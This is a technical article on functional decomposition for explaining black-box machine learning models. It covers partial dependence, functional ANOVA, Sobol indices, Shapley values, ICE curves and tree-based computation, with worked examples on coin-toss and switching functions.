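# Global and instance-level functional decomposition of black-box models

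## How a model can be written as a sum of parts

A functional decomposition represents a function of many inputs as a sum of simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few of them. Statisticians have used such sums since the 1940s, at first to trace the variance of a quantity to its sources. Researchers in interpretable machine learning now use them to explain the predictions of trained models. Several popular explanation tools, including partial dependence plots and SHAP values, add up the same terms in different ways.

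The model is usually a black box. It is a function f that takes a list of d feature values, x = (x1, ..., xd), and returns a number such as a predicted house price or the probability of a disease. An analyst can query f on any input and record the output, but cannot read the reasons for that output from the model's internals, which may consist of thousands of trees or millions of weights. A decomposition needs only the queries, plus some data to show which inputs are typical. It has the form

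f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), summed over every set S of features,

where x_S stands for the values of the features in S. The component for the empty set, f_∅, is a constant. A component with one feature is a main effect, and a component with two or more is an interaction. Three features give eight components: the constant, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. The number doubles with every further feature, so ten features give 1,024 components and thirty give more than a billion.

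### Why the split needs a rule

Toss two fair coins, write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the model be f = x1 AND x2, which returns 1 if both coins land heads and 0 otherwise. This is the product x1·x2, and the obvious reading is that the function is pure interaction, with no main effects at all. But the same function is also

1/4 + ½(x1 − ½) + ½(x2 − ½) + ¼(2x1 − 1)(2x2 − 1),

which has a constant, two main effects and an interaction. Both formulas give the right output on all four tosses.

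*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses Boolean functions of this kind to show four sets of effects that look contradictory but define the same model. The same problem arises with continuous features. The function x1 + x2 + x1·x2 appears to have two main effects and an interaction, but it equals (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which has only a product and a constant. Any model f can even be decomposed by putting all of f into the component for the full feature set and setting every other component to zero, which is valid but explains nothing.

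Requiring the components to sum to f therefore does little to determine them, and choosing one decomposition takes a further criterion. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) proves that this criterion is always a rule for removing features from the model. Given a way to remove any group of features, one can build the components one at a time by subtraction. Conversely, given any valid decomposition, one can define "f without the features outside S" as the sum of the components whose features all lie in S. This sum depends only on the features in S and equals f when no features are removed, which are the paper's only requirements for a removal rule. Even the useless decomposition corresponds to a rule, under which the output drops to zero as soon as any feature is missing. People who disagree about which decomposition is right are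 therefore disagreeing about what the model would do without a feature.

### Three ways to leave a feature out

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so leaving a feature out means replacing its value with another. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output at the instance x when the features in S keep their values and the others take values from a reference distribution. It equals the prediction f(x) when S contains every feature, and the average output over the reference distribution when S is empty.

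*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three choices of reference distribution. The one that requires the least computation is a fixed baseline b, a single reference input that supplies every missing value, so that each v(S) takes one query. However, the decomposition depends heavily on b. For example, the AND model returns 1 for the toss (1,1). With the baseline (0,0), keeping only one head gives an output of 0, so the whole output of 1 is assigned to the interaction. With the baseline (1,1), the constant is already 1 and every other component is zero.

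The marginal rule draws the missing features from their own joint distribution, regardless of the kept features' values. In practice, the analyst takes rows from the data, overwrites the kept features with the instance's values, and averages the model's outputs. The conditional rule draws the missing features from their distribution given the kept ones, which is harder because the analyst must first estimate that distribution.

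The marginal and conditional rules agree when features are independent but can differ when they are dependent. Suppose the two coins always landed the same way up. At (1,1), the marginal rule would still make v({1}) equal to ½, since the second coin is heads half the time, but it would involve querying the model on a head and a tail, which never occur together. The conditional rule would make v({1}) equal to 1, because a head on the first coin guarantees a head on the second.

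Fumagalli and colleagues also state that all three rules coincide when the features are independent, the model is linear in each feature with the others held fixed, and the baseline is set to the feature means. The AND model with fair coins meets these conditions if the baseline is (½, ½), which no actual toss of the two coins can produce.

### From the value function to the components

The constant is f_∅ = v(∅). A main effect is what the model's expected output gains when one feature gets its true value back, so f_1 = v({1}) − v(∅). The interaction of two features is whatever their joint value leaves over once the constant and both main effects have taken their part:

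f_12 = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

The last term has a plus sign because v({1}) and v({2}) each contain the constant, and subtracting both takes it away once too often. Carrying on in this way to larger sets gives the inclusion-exclusion formula

f_S(x) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L), summed over every subset L of S, including S itself and the empty set,

where |S| is the number of features in S. Adding the components back up over all the subsets of a set T returns v(T), so the components and the value function carry the same information. Combinatorialists call this step Möbius inversion, and game theorists call the resulting terms Harsanyi dividends. A component with s features takes 2^s values of v.

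For the independent, fair coins at (1,1), the four values are v(∅) = ¼, v({1}) = v({2}) = ½ and v({1,2}) = 1. The constant is ¼, each main effect is ½ − ¼ = ¼, and the interaction is 1 − ½ − ½ + ¼ = ¼. The prediction of 1 is therefore the sum of four equal parts. The same arithmetic gives the table's entries for the other tosses.

| Toss (x1, x2) | Output | Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction |
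|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

This is the longer of the two formulas above, but now a rule singles it out. Lengerich and colleagues point out that OR has almost the same decomposition. Its main effects are identical to those of AND, but its constant is ¾ and its interaction has the same size with the opposite sign. Both interactions are a rescaled XOR, the function that indicates whether the two coins differ.

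### Partial dependence

The most familiar use of the marginal rule is the partial dependence plot. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) defined the partial dependence of a model on a feature as the model's average output when that feature is set to a given value and the rest vary as in the data. Computing one point of the curve involves overwriting the feature with the chosen value in every row, running the model on all the rows, and averaging the outputs. The curve for feature j is f_∅ + f_j, the constant plus the main effect. A partial dependence surface for two features is the sum of the constant, both main effects, and the interaction between the two features.

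Friedman preferred marginal to conditional averaging because a conditional average also picks up apparent effects that come only from associations between the features. If the model is additive in a feature, the marginal curve gives that feature's contribution exactly, up to a constant. Otherwise the curve is a summary, and he warned that a collection of such plots can rarely describe a model completely. For the AND model, the first coin's curve rises from 0 to ½, although on any single toss, turning that coin from tails to heads changes the output by 0 or 1.

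One of Friedman's examples is much like the coins. He trained boosted trees on 13,317 garnets to predict the concentration of titanium dioxide from eleven other variables, and gallium and zirconium were the most influential. The partial dependence surface for that pair showed that the model hardly responds to either element when the other is at its lowest, and responds more strongly as the other rises, which neither element's own curve could have shown.

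### Functional ANOVA and the variance split

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) instead obtains a unique decomposition by requiring every component except the constant to average to zero over each of its own features. When features are independent, the components from the marginal rule meet this requirement. Averaging v(L ∪ {k}) over feature k gives v(L), and these two terms have opposite signs in the inclusion-exclusion formula, so the terms cancel in pairs.

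The idea goes back to Hoeffding's 1948 paper *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*. Giles Hooker applied it to machine-learned black boxes in 2004. According to *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), the versions for dependent features come from Charles Stone in 1994 and Hooker in 2007.

When the features are independent, the zero averages make the components orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different components averages to zero. If S and T are different sets, one of them contains a feature that the other lacks, and averaging over that feature first makes the product zero. The covariances are therefore zero, and the variance of the model is the sum of the variances of its components. With dependent features, a component need only be orthogonal to those on subsets of its own features, a weaker property that *Generalized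 Functional ANOVA* (2026) calls hierarchical orthogonality.

Dividing each component's variance by the output's variance gives its Sobol index, and these indices add up to 1. In the table above, every non-constant component is +¼ on two tosses and −¼ on the other two, so each has variance 1/16. The output has variance ¼ × ¾ = 3/16, so the two main effects and the interaction each account for a third of it. A feature's total index is the sum of the indices of all components that involve it, which is ⅔ for each coin. The two totals sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

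Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, thought the indices themselves were "more or less evident" and that the breakthrough was an algorithm for estimating them from the model's outputs alone. The algorithm draws one input at random, then a second that shares the features in S and has fresh values for the rest. The average product of the two outputs, minus the squared mean output, is the combined variance of all the components that use only features in S. For the first coin, the product is 1 only when the shared coin and both draws of the other coin are heads, so the average product is 1/8. Subtracting the squared mean, 1/16, gives the same 1/16 as before.

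He also worked through a product of eight factors, one per feature. The factors for the two strong features range from 0 to 2, and those for the six weak features only from 0.75 to 1.25. The index is 0.329 for each strong feature, 0.021 for each weak one, and 0.110 for the interaction of the two strong features. Main effects account for about 78% of the variance, even though the formula is a product and looks like pure interaction.

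### The Shapley value

Users often want a single number for each feature of one prediction, and then the interactions have to go somewhere. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, splits each interaction equally among the features in it:

φ_i(x) = Σ f_S(x) / |S|, summed over the sets S that contain feature i.

At (1,1), each coin's share is its main effect of ¼ plus half of the interaction, or ⅜. The two shares add up to ¾, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the constant of ¼.

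The more common definition adds the features back one at a time in random order and averages the change in v when each is added. If the first coin is added first, v rises by v({1}) − v(∅) = ¼. If it is added second, v rises by v({1,2}) − v({2}) = ½. The average is again ⅜. SHAP, the usual software for computing these values, can use different value functions, so two SHAP values for the same prediction may be based on different replacement rules.

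The equal split follows from Shapley's axioms. Gevaert and Saeys prove this by starting with a game whose value is 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group contribute nothing, so they must get nothing. Players inside it are interchangeable, so they must get equal shares. Any game is a weighted sum of such games, with the components f_S as the weights, and under the axioms the shares must add up in the same way.

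A user may not want an equal split. Fumagalli and colleagues place the Shapley value between the pure effect, which is the main effect alone, and the full effect, which credits a feature with the whole of every component it belongs to. For a coin at (1,1), the pure effect is ¼, the Shapley value is ⅜ and the full effect is ½.

A feature's pure effect and its Shapley value can have opposite signs. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model scored it at about 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word "but" has a negative pure effect. Its Shapley value is positive because the word interacts positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable". Both values are correct, but a reader's idea of what the word did will depend on which one they see.

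### One number, one function, or one value per instance

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) sorts explanations into three kinds by what they may depend on. A single-value global explanation, such as the Sobol indices, gives each feature one number for the whole model. These numbers are easy to rank but leave out a lot. For example, AND and OR have the same Sobol indices, because variance does not depend on the sign of the interaction.

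A global explanation here gives each set of features a function that depends only on the values of those features. The components f_S are such functions, so any two instances with the same value of x1 have the same main effect of x1. In the coin example, this main effect is ¼ whenever the first coin lands heads.

A local explanation may depend on the entire instance, as the Shapley value does. When the first coin is heads, its Shapley value is ⅜ if the second coin is also heads and ⅛ if it is tails. The main effect is ¼ in both cases, and the interaction adds ⅛ in the first and subtracts ⅛ in the second.

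## Why a global summary does not describe a single prediction

Partial dependence plots and Sobol indices describe a model over a whole dataset, but people also use them to explain single predictions. If the plot for income slopes upwards and income does not interact with any other feature, a higher income would have raised a loan applicant's score. If income does interact with other features, this conclusion can be wrong for her, because opposite effects may have cancelled in the average or the plot may omit the components that matter for her. A Sobol index gives the size of an effect but not its sign or where it occurs.

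### Opposite effects cancel

Let f = 3·x1·x2, where x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability and x1 has a mean of zero. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) uses this product in a toy model. For any one instance, the output is a straight line in x1, with slope 3 if x2 is 1 and −3 if x2 is −1. The partial dependence of x1 is the average of the two lines, which is zero everywhere. The plot would therefore suggest that the model ignores x1, even though the slope is 3 or −3 for every instance. In the decomposition, the constant and both main effects are zero, and the interaction is the whole function.

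How much the effects of x1 cancel depends on the data as well as the model. If the model stayed the same but x2 were 1 for 90% of instances, the partial dependence of x1 would have a slope of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4. The plot would then be roughly right for those instances and have the wrong sign for the other 10%.

Trained models behave in the same way. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the slope of the outcome in x2 is 5 when x3 is at least zero and −5 otherwise. They fitted boosted trees to the data, and the partial dependence plot for x2 was almost flat, even though a scatterplot of the raw data clearly shows that x2 and the outcome are related.

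In the formula for Hiabu's car insurance example in *Lecture 10*, owning a sports car raises the claim rate by 30% for drivers aged 18 to 34, lowers it by 30% for those aged 45 to 64, and makes no difference in between. The partial dependence plot shows almost no effect. Hiabu then decomposed a boosted-tree model of the same data. For the ten policyholders whose results he prints, the main effect of the sports car is about 0.004 in size. For eight of them, its interaction with age is more than ten times as large.

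An average can mislead even when the effects it combines only partly cancel. *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, describes a model of bike rentals whose average curve has a bump around midday. Commuters mostly ride at about 8am and 6pm, and weekend riders around lunchtime, so the average fits neither group well.

### Components left out

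Approximating a prediction by adding the constant and the main effects leaves an error equal to the sum of all the interactions at that instance. If the features are independent, this error averages zero over the data, and its mean square is the sum of the variances of the omitted interactions. These averages do not limit the error for a particular instance.

In Sobol′'s product of eight factors, the main effects account for about 78% of the variance, but the error from using only the constant and main effects varies widely between inputs. Each factor averages 1. If seven of the factors equal 1, the constant and main effects reproduce the prediction exactly, whatever the eighth is. If all eight are at their maximum, the prediction is 2 × 2 × 1.25⁶ ≈ 15.3, but the constant and main effects add up to only 1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.25 = 4.5. Someone who knew only that the root-mean-square error over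 all inputs is about 0.47 would not expect an error of almost 11.

Plotting pairs of features recovers some of what is missing, if the analyst picks the right pairs. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, constructed the function x1²·x2·(1 + x3) with independent features, where x2 and x3 both average −1. The factor (1 + x3) then averages zero, so the partial dependence of x1 is exactly zero. They trained several kinds of model on 100,000 samples, and the plot for x1 was nearly flat for all of them. The surface for x1 and x2 together is also flat, because it still averages over x3. The effect of x1 appears only when x1 is paired with x3, which gives −x1²·(1 + x3), and the analyst cannot tell from the flat plots that x3 is the feature to try.

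Part of the effect here is in a third-order component, which no plot of one or two features can include. This differs from 3·x1·x2, where the two-feature surface is the entire model and cancellation had moved the whole effect into a component that a pair plot includes.

### Variance shares have no sign and no location

Sobol indices avoid some of this because the variance of an interaction cannot cancel. The interaction in 3·x1·x2 has an index of 1, which correctly assigns it all of the variance. But −3·x1·x2 has the same indices, just as AND and OR did in the coin example. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) adds that an index does not show whether the output rises steadily with a feature, curves, or jumps at a threshold, which an engineer needs to know when choosing a design.

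Indices also do not show where in the input space a feature matters. A function from Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, makes this plain. With their coefficients all set to 1, it is

f = x1 + x2 if x6 ≤ 0, and f = x3 + x4 if x6 > 0.

Let the features be independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. The value of x6 determines which of two simple rules applies, and the function does not depend on x5.

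If only x1 is known, there is an even chance that the model uses it, so its main effect is x1/2. Once x6 is also known, x1 contributes either its full value or nothing, so the interaction of x1 and x6 is x1/2 when x6 ≤ 0 and −x1/2 when x6 > 0. The same holds for x2. The main effects of x3 and x4 are also half the feature's value, but their interactions with x6 have the opposite signs. The switch, x6, has no main effect because both rules average zero, and every other component is zero.

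That leaves eight non-zero components. A uniform feature on [−1, 1] has a variance of 1/3, so half of it has a variance of 1/12, and each component contributes one eighth of the total variance of 2/3. The total index is ¼ for each of x1, x2, x3 and x4, and ½ for x6. Although x1 and x3 have the same total index, for any given instance one of them has its full effect and the other has none.

### ICE curves

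The most direct remedy is to plot a separate curve for each instance instead of averaging. Goldstein and colleagues proposed this and called the curves individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. To draw one, the analyst varies the chosen feature over a range of values, keeps the instance's other features fixed, and records the model's output at each value. The average of these curves over the data is the partial dependence curve, so computing a partial dependence plot already includes all the model queries that the ICE plot needs.

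For 3·x1·x2, the ICE lines for x1 form an X, half rising and half falling, and the partial dependence line runs flat through the middle. In the switching function, the ICE curve for x3 is flat when x6 ≤ 0 and has slope 1 otherwise. The partial dependence curve has slope ½, which does not match the slope for any instance.

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein and colleagues used data from a clinical trial in which 156 depressed patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They fitted a tree-based model to predict each patient's depression score after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other variables. Switching treatment changed individual patients' predicted scores by anything from −3 to +3 points, even though the flat partial dependence on treatment would suggest that the choice does not matter. They describe this span, almost 20% of the observed range, as highly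 clinically significant. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

Such a difference could be a quirk of the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that varying curves may come from noise or overfitting as well as from real differences between patients. Goldstein and colleagues devised a visual test for this. They created artificial data in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone, retrained the model on it, and drew the ICE plot. They repeated this until they had 19 artificial plots, then mixed in the real one. If a viewer can pick out the real plot from the 20, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. The real plot was easy to spot for the depression data, but in a second dataset, on the quality of white wines, the real plot for pH was easy to confuse with one of the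 artificial ones.

This test matters more for claims about patients or wines than for explaining a prediction, because an interaction that the model learned from noise still affects its output.

### The gap between one curve and the average

ICE curves start at different heights, which can hide differences in their shapes, so Goldstein and colleagues also centre them by subtracting from each curve its value at a common starting point. The decomposition shows what a centred curve contains.

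Let t be the value to which the analyst moves feature j, and t0 the starting point. Write x_rest for the instance's other features. The ICE curve is the model's output, so it is the sum of all the components:

ICE(t) = [all components without j] + f_j(t) + Σ f_S(t, x_rest),

where the sum runs over every interaction S that contains j. The terms in square brackets do not change along the curve. Subtracting the value at t0 removes them:

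ICE(t) − ICE(t0) = f_j(t) − f_j(t0) + Σ [f_S(t, x_rest) − f_S(t0, x_rest)].

The partial dependence curve is f_∅ + f_j(t), so its centred version is just f_j(t) − f_j(t0). The difference between the two centred curves is

Σ [f_S(t, x_rest) − f_S(t0, x_rest)].

The difference between an instance's centred ICE curve and the centred partial dependence curve is the total change in the interactions that contain feature j as the feature moves from t0 to t. If there are no such interactions, all the centred ICE curves coincide with the centred partial dependence curve. Any distance between the two curves is exactly what the partial dependence plot leaves out about that instance.

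One can also centre each curve by subtracting its mean over the feature's values. With independent features, each interaction involving feature j averages zero over that feature, so centring leaves it unchanged. The gap between the centred ICE and partial dependence curves then equals the interactions themselves instead of their change. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the function x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2, where all features average zero. The ICE curve for x1 contains all four terms. Centring it leaves x1 + x1·x2, and the centred partial dependence is x1, so the gap is x1·x2.

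The gap can measure how badly the average represents individual instances. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) calls this interaction-related heterogeneity and defines it both at each value of a feature and for the feature as a whole. With independent features and mean-centred curves, the average squared gap over instances and feature values equals the combined variance of all interactions containing that feature. This is the difference between the feature's total and main-effect Sobol indices, multiplied by the output variance. *GRANITE* proves the same equality summed over all features. For 3·x1·x2 with x1 of variance 1, the average squared gap is 9, which is the model's entire variance.

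Palar and colleagues instead take the standard deviation of each ICE curve and average these values over the instances, so that rising and falling curves no longer offset each other. They prove for several classes of functions that the result is at least as large as the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve. This holds for any model, because the standard deviation of an average of curves cannot exceed the average of their standard deviations. In the sign-flip example, again with x1 of variance 1, the ICE measure for x1 is 3 and the partial dependence measure is 0.

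Palar and colleagues propose two further numbers to detect interactions, but neither works on the sign-flip example. The first measures how much the curves' standard deviations vary between instances. Every curve here has a standard deviation of 3, so this number is zero even though the model is pure interaction. The second uses the correlation of each curve with the partial dependence curve, which is undefined when the partial dependence curve is flat, as it is here. They recognise this second problem and do not interpret the correlation when the partial dependence measure is below 0.5% of the ICE measure. They treat such a low ratio as a sign that interactions dominate, so the ratio would detect the interaction in this example.

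### What ICE curves leave open

An ICE plot shows that a feature interacts with other features, but not which ones. Herbinger's thesis, *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2023), plots the effect of age on the predicted survival of the 891 passengers in the Titanic dataset. For a 19-year-old woman in first class, the predicted probability stays high when her age is varied, with slight dips in childhood and at older ages. For a 22-year-old man in third class, it is low and nearly constant across adult ages but rises steeply in early childhood. With all 891 curves in one plot, a reader cannot tell which other features account for such differences.

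Colouring the curves by a second feature can reveal an interaction between the two features. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a model of Boston house prices in which a neighbourhood's age had almost no effect on average. The predicted price tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods with larger homes and fall in those with smaller homes. But the analyst has to guess which feature to colour by, and one colour scale cannot easily display an interaction among three or more features. Correlation makes the guess harder. *Interpretability-by-Design* points out that an interaction with one feature also raises the heterogeneity along features correlated with it, so a correlated feature may look as good a choice as the one that actually interacts.

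Each curve also varies only one feature. For f = 3·x1·x2 at x1 = x2 = 1, the output is 3. Changing x1 to −1 lowers it to −3, and so does changing x2 to −1. Changing both gives 3, whereas adding the two separate changes of −6 to the original output would give −9.

Finally, ICE curves include predictions for inputs that may never occur. Only one point on each curve, where the feature has its observed value, comes from the data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest on simulated data with no observations where x1 and x2 were both positive. The ICE curves for instances with positive x2 still continued into that empty region and rose steeply there. They recommend marking the observed point on each curve so that readers can see how far the rest of the curve is from any data. The markers do not remove the extrapolation. The partial dependence curve has the same problem because it is the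 average of the ICE curves, and it lacks these markers.

### Nothing is lost if every term is kept

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that two ways of decomposing a prediction at an instance x give the same list of values. One derives the component functions f_S over the whole input space and then evaluates each at x. The other computes the value function v(S) only at x, for every set of features, and applies the inclusion-exclusion formula to those numbers. This result complicates the impression so far that global components are unsuitable for explaining a single prediction.

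Each component is a sum of averages of the model, some added and some subtracted. The first analyst combines the averages as functions and then evaluates the result at x, while the second evaluates each average at x and then combines the values. Both get the same value because the order of these steps doesn't matter. This holds for dependent features too, as long as both analysts replace missing features in the same way.

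In the sign-flip example, the prediction at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 is −3. The expected output is 0 when neither feature or only one is known, so the inclusion-exclusion formula gives an interaction of −3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −3. The global interaction 3·x1·x2 has the same value there. The flat partial dependence plot correctly showed no main effect, because positive and negative effects cancel in the average. The entire effect is in the interaction, which retains its sign and depends on the instance.

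The complete global decomposition is therefore also the decomposition of each individual prediction. The mismatches above come from summarizing it, either with a plot that omits terms or with an index that squares and averages them. Avoiding these mismatches requires keeping every term, and there are very many.

### A share for a feature that does nothing

Even a complete decomposition can surprise a user who wants to know what the model did with one input. Consider the switching function at x1 = 0.4, x2 = 0.2, x3 = 0.8, x4 = −0.6 and x6 = −0.5. Since x6 is below zero, the output is x1 + x2 = 0.6, and x3 and x4 have no influence on it. The formulas derived earlier give the following components. The last column shows how fast the output changes with a small change in each feature.

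| Feature | Value | Main effect | Interaction with x6 | Shapley value | Slope at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| x3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| x4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0 |
| x6 | −0.5 | 0 | – | 0.1 | 0 |

The main effects add up to 0.4 and the four interactions to 0.2, for a total of 0.6. The largest main effect is that of x3, which the model does not use for this prediction. The interaction between x3 and x6 cancels that effect exactly.

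The Shapley value of each of the first four features is its main effect plus half of its interaction with the switch. For x1 this is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, for x2 it is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, for x3 it is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and for x4 it is −0.3 + 0.15 = −0.15. The switch gets the other half of each interaction. The four interactions sum to 0.2, so its value is 0.2/2 = 0.1. The five values add up to 0.6.

The list of components shows that the two entries for x3 cancel. This is not visible in the Shapley value, which gives x3 only half of the interaction. Amoukou and Brunel explain the result through the sets of features that do not include x6. If x3 is added before x6, the value of x6 is still unknown and the rule x3 + x4 has an even chance of applying, so the expected output rises by 0.4. If x3 is added after x6, the expected output does not change. Both orders are equally likely, so the average is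 0.2.

They regard this as a defect and extend the argument to piecewise linear models in general. They argue that a good local attribution gives nothing to a feature that neither affects the output nor depends statistically on features that do. The 0.2 is still a correct measure of how the expected output changes as one learns the features of x, starting from the reference distribution, but it depends on inputs unlike x. If the switch were above zero with probability p instead of ½, the Shapley value of x3 would be 0.8 × p/2. With p = 0.1 it would drop from 0.2 to 0.04, although neither the instance nor the model's treatment of it has changed.

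Conversely, a feature that affects the output may get a Shapley value of zero. Hiabu's lecture gives the example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with features of mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and the interaction is −0.8. The Shapley value of x1 is its main effect plus half the interaction, or 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Yet raising x1 by a small amount lowers the output by 0.4 times that amount.

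The full effect, which credits each feature with the whole of its interactions, would correct the entry for x3, since 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. But the full effects of the five features are 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8 instead of 0.6 because each interaction counts twice. The full effect of x1 would also be zero if x1 equaled its mean of zero, even though the slope there is still 1.

### Two meanings of the structure of a prediction

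Could a user who has the whole list of component values work out what the model does near x? Compare the switching function with a second model in which x6 shifts the weights gradually:

g = (½ − x6)·(x1 + x2) + (½ + x6)·(x3 + x4).

The main effects of g are also half of each feature's value. Its interactions with x6 are −x6·x1, −x6·x2, x6·x3 and x6·x4. At x6 = −0.5 these equal 0.2, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, as in the table. Both models therefore have the same prediction, component values and Shapley values at x. But if x6 rises from −0.5 to −0.4, f stays at 0.6 and g falls to 0.56. At x6 = −0.4, raising x3 would have no effect on f and a small positive effect on g. Detecting this difference requires the component functions themselves, not just their values at x.

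"The structure of a prediction" can thus mean two things. One is an exact account of how the prediction differs from the average over a reference distribution, and that account includes x3. The other is the rule the model follows near x, which here is to add x1 and x2 as long as x6 stays at or below zero. A loan applicant needs the account to understand why her score differs from the typical one, and the rule to know what would happen if she changed something.

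## Keeping every interaction term and reading it off at the instance

Two papers at the same 2023 conference showed how to obtain the complete list of components. Hiabu and colleagues began with the whole function and looked for components that yield both partial dependence plots and SHAP values. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, began with the Shapley values of one prediction and added interactions until none were left to add. The two methods produce the same components if both use the marginal rule to replace missing features.

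### Starting from the whole function

Hiabu and colleagues pin the components down with a condition that they call marginal identification. For every set of features S,

Σ ∫ f_T(x_T) p_S(x_S) dx_S = 0, summed over every set T that shares at least one feature with S,

where p_S is the joint density of the features in S. In other words, averaging the model over the features in S makes all the components that involve any of those features cancel, and only the other components remain. Exactly one decomposition meets this condition for every S. It is the one that the inclusion-exclusion formula gives under the marginal rule.

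If S contains every feature except j, averaging the model over S leaves only the constant and the main effect of j. This is the familiar formula for partial dependence, and it holds whether or not the features are independent.

Functional ANOVA requires each component to average zero by itself, whereas marginal identification requires this only of their sum. The difference matters when features are dependent. An example is m = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, the function from Hiabu's lecture, where both features have mean zero and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. The product x1·x2 then averages 0.3, and the components are as follows.

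| Component | Formula | Value at (1, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Main effect of x1 | x1 − 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Main effect of x2 | x2 − 0.6 | −1.3 |
| Interaction | 2·x1·x2 + 0.6 | −0.8 |

Averaged over x1, the main effect of x1 is −0.6 and the interaction is 0.6, so they cancel, as the condition requires. The values in the last column add up to the prediction, −1.1.

x1 has a Shapley value of zero at this point because its main effect and its half of the interaction cancel. Hiabu and colleagues use this example to argue more broadly that a local explanation cannot be meaningful with correlated features unless it lists all the interactions. Part of their argument is that two models that agree wherever there are data can still have different SHAP values, because these values also depend on predictions for inputs that never occur. That is true, but the components have the same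 weakness because they come from the same averages. The cancellation is the better argument, and it does not require correlation. If x1 and x2 were uncorrelated, the Shapley value of x1 would be x1·(1 + x2). When x2 = −1, this is zero for every value of x1, although the model's slope in x1 is −1.

### Why trees make the full list affordable

For a general model with d features, the decomposition takes 2^d averages at each instance. Boosted trees and random forests are sums of small functions, and the decomposition of a sum is the sum of the decompositions. An analyst can therefore decompose each tree separately and add up the results.

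Hiabu and colleagues give the example of a model with two trees, one that splits on features 1 and 2 and another on features 3, 4 and 5. Treating the model as a single function of five features requires 2⁵ − 1 = 31 marginal averages, while treating the trees separately requires (2² − 1) + (2³ − 1) = 10, none of which averages over more than three features.

The depth of the trees further limits the number of components. The path to a leaf at depth six tests at most six features, so no component can involve more than six. With thirty features, this leaves at most 768,212 components instead of more than a billion. Most of those are zero, because a component can be non-zero only if all its features occur together on a path in some tree.

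### Getting the averages right

The decomposition is only as good as the averages used to compute it. When the boosted-tree algorithm in the appendix of Hiabu and colleagues reaches a split on a missing feature, it takes the shortcut of following both branches and weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, a fast and widely used method for computing Shapley values of tree models, takes the same shortcut.

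*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard et al., 2024), a follow-up from Hiabu's group, proves that this can fail when features are dependent. The error may remain no matter how much data there is, and two trees with identical predictions can receive different explanations.

The coin example from the start illustrates this if the two fair coins match on 90% of tosses. The model is again x1 AND x2. One tree for this model splits on x1 first and then, if x1 is heads, on x2. Another splits on x2 first. The results at (1,1) are as follows.

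| Method | Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Shortcut, x1 split first | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Shortcut, x2 split first | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

In the first tree, 90% of the training rows that pass the first split with heads also have heads on the second coin, so the shortcut computes v({1}) as 0.9. The marginal rule gives 0.5, because the second coin lands heads half the time. The shortcut thus assigns most of the interaction to the main effect of whichever coin is at the root.

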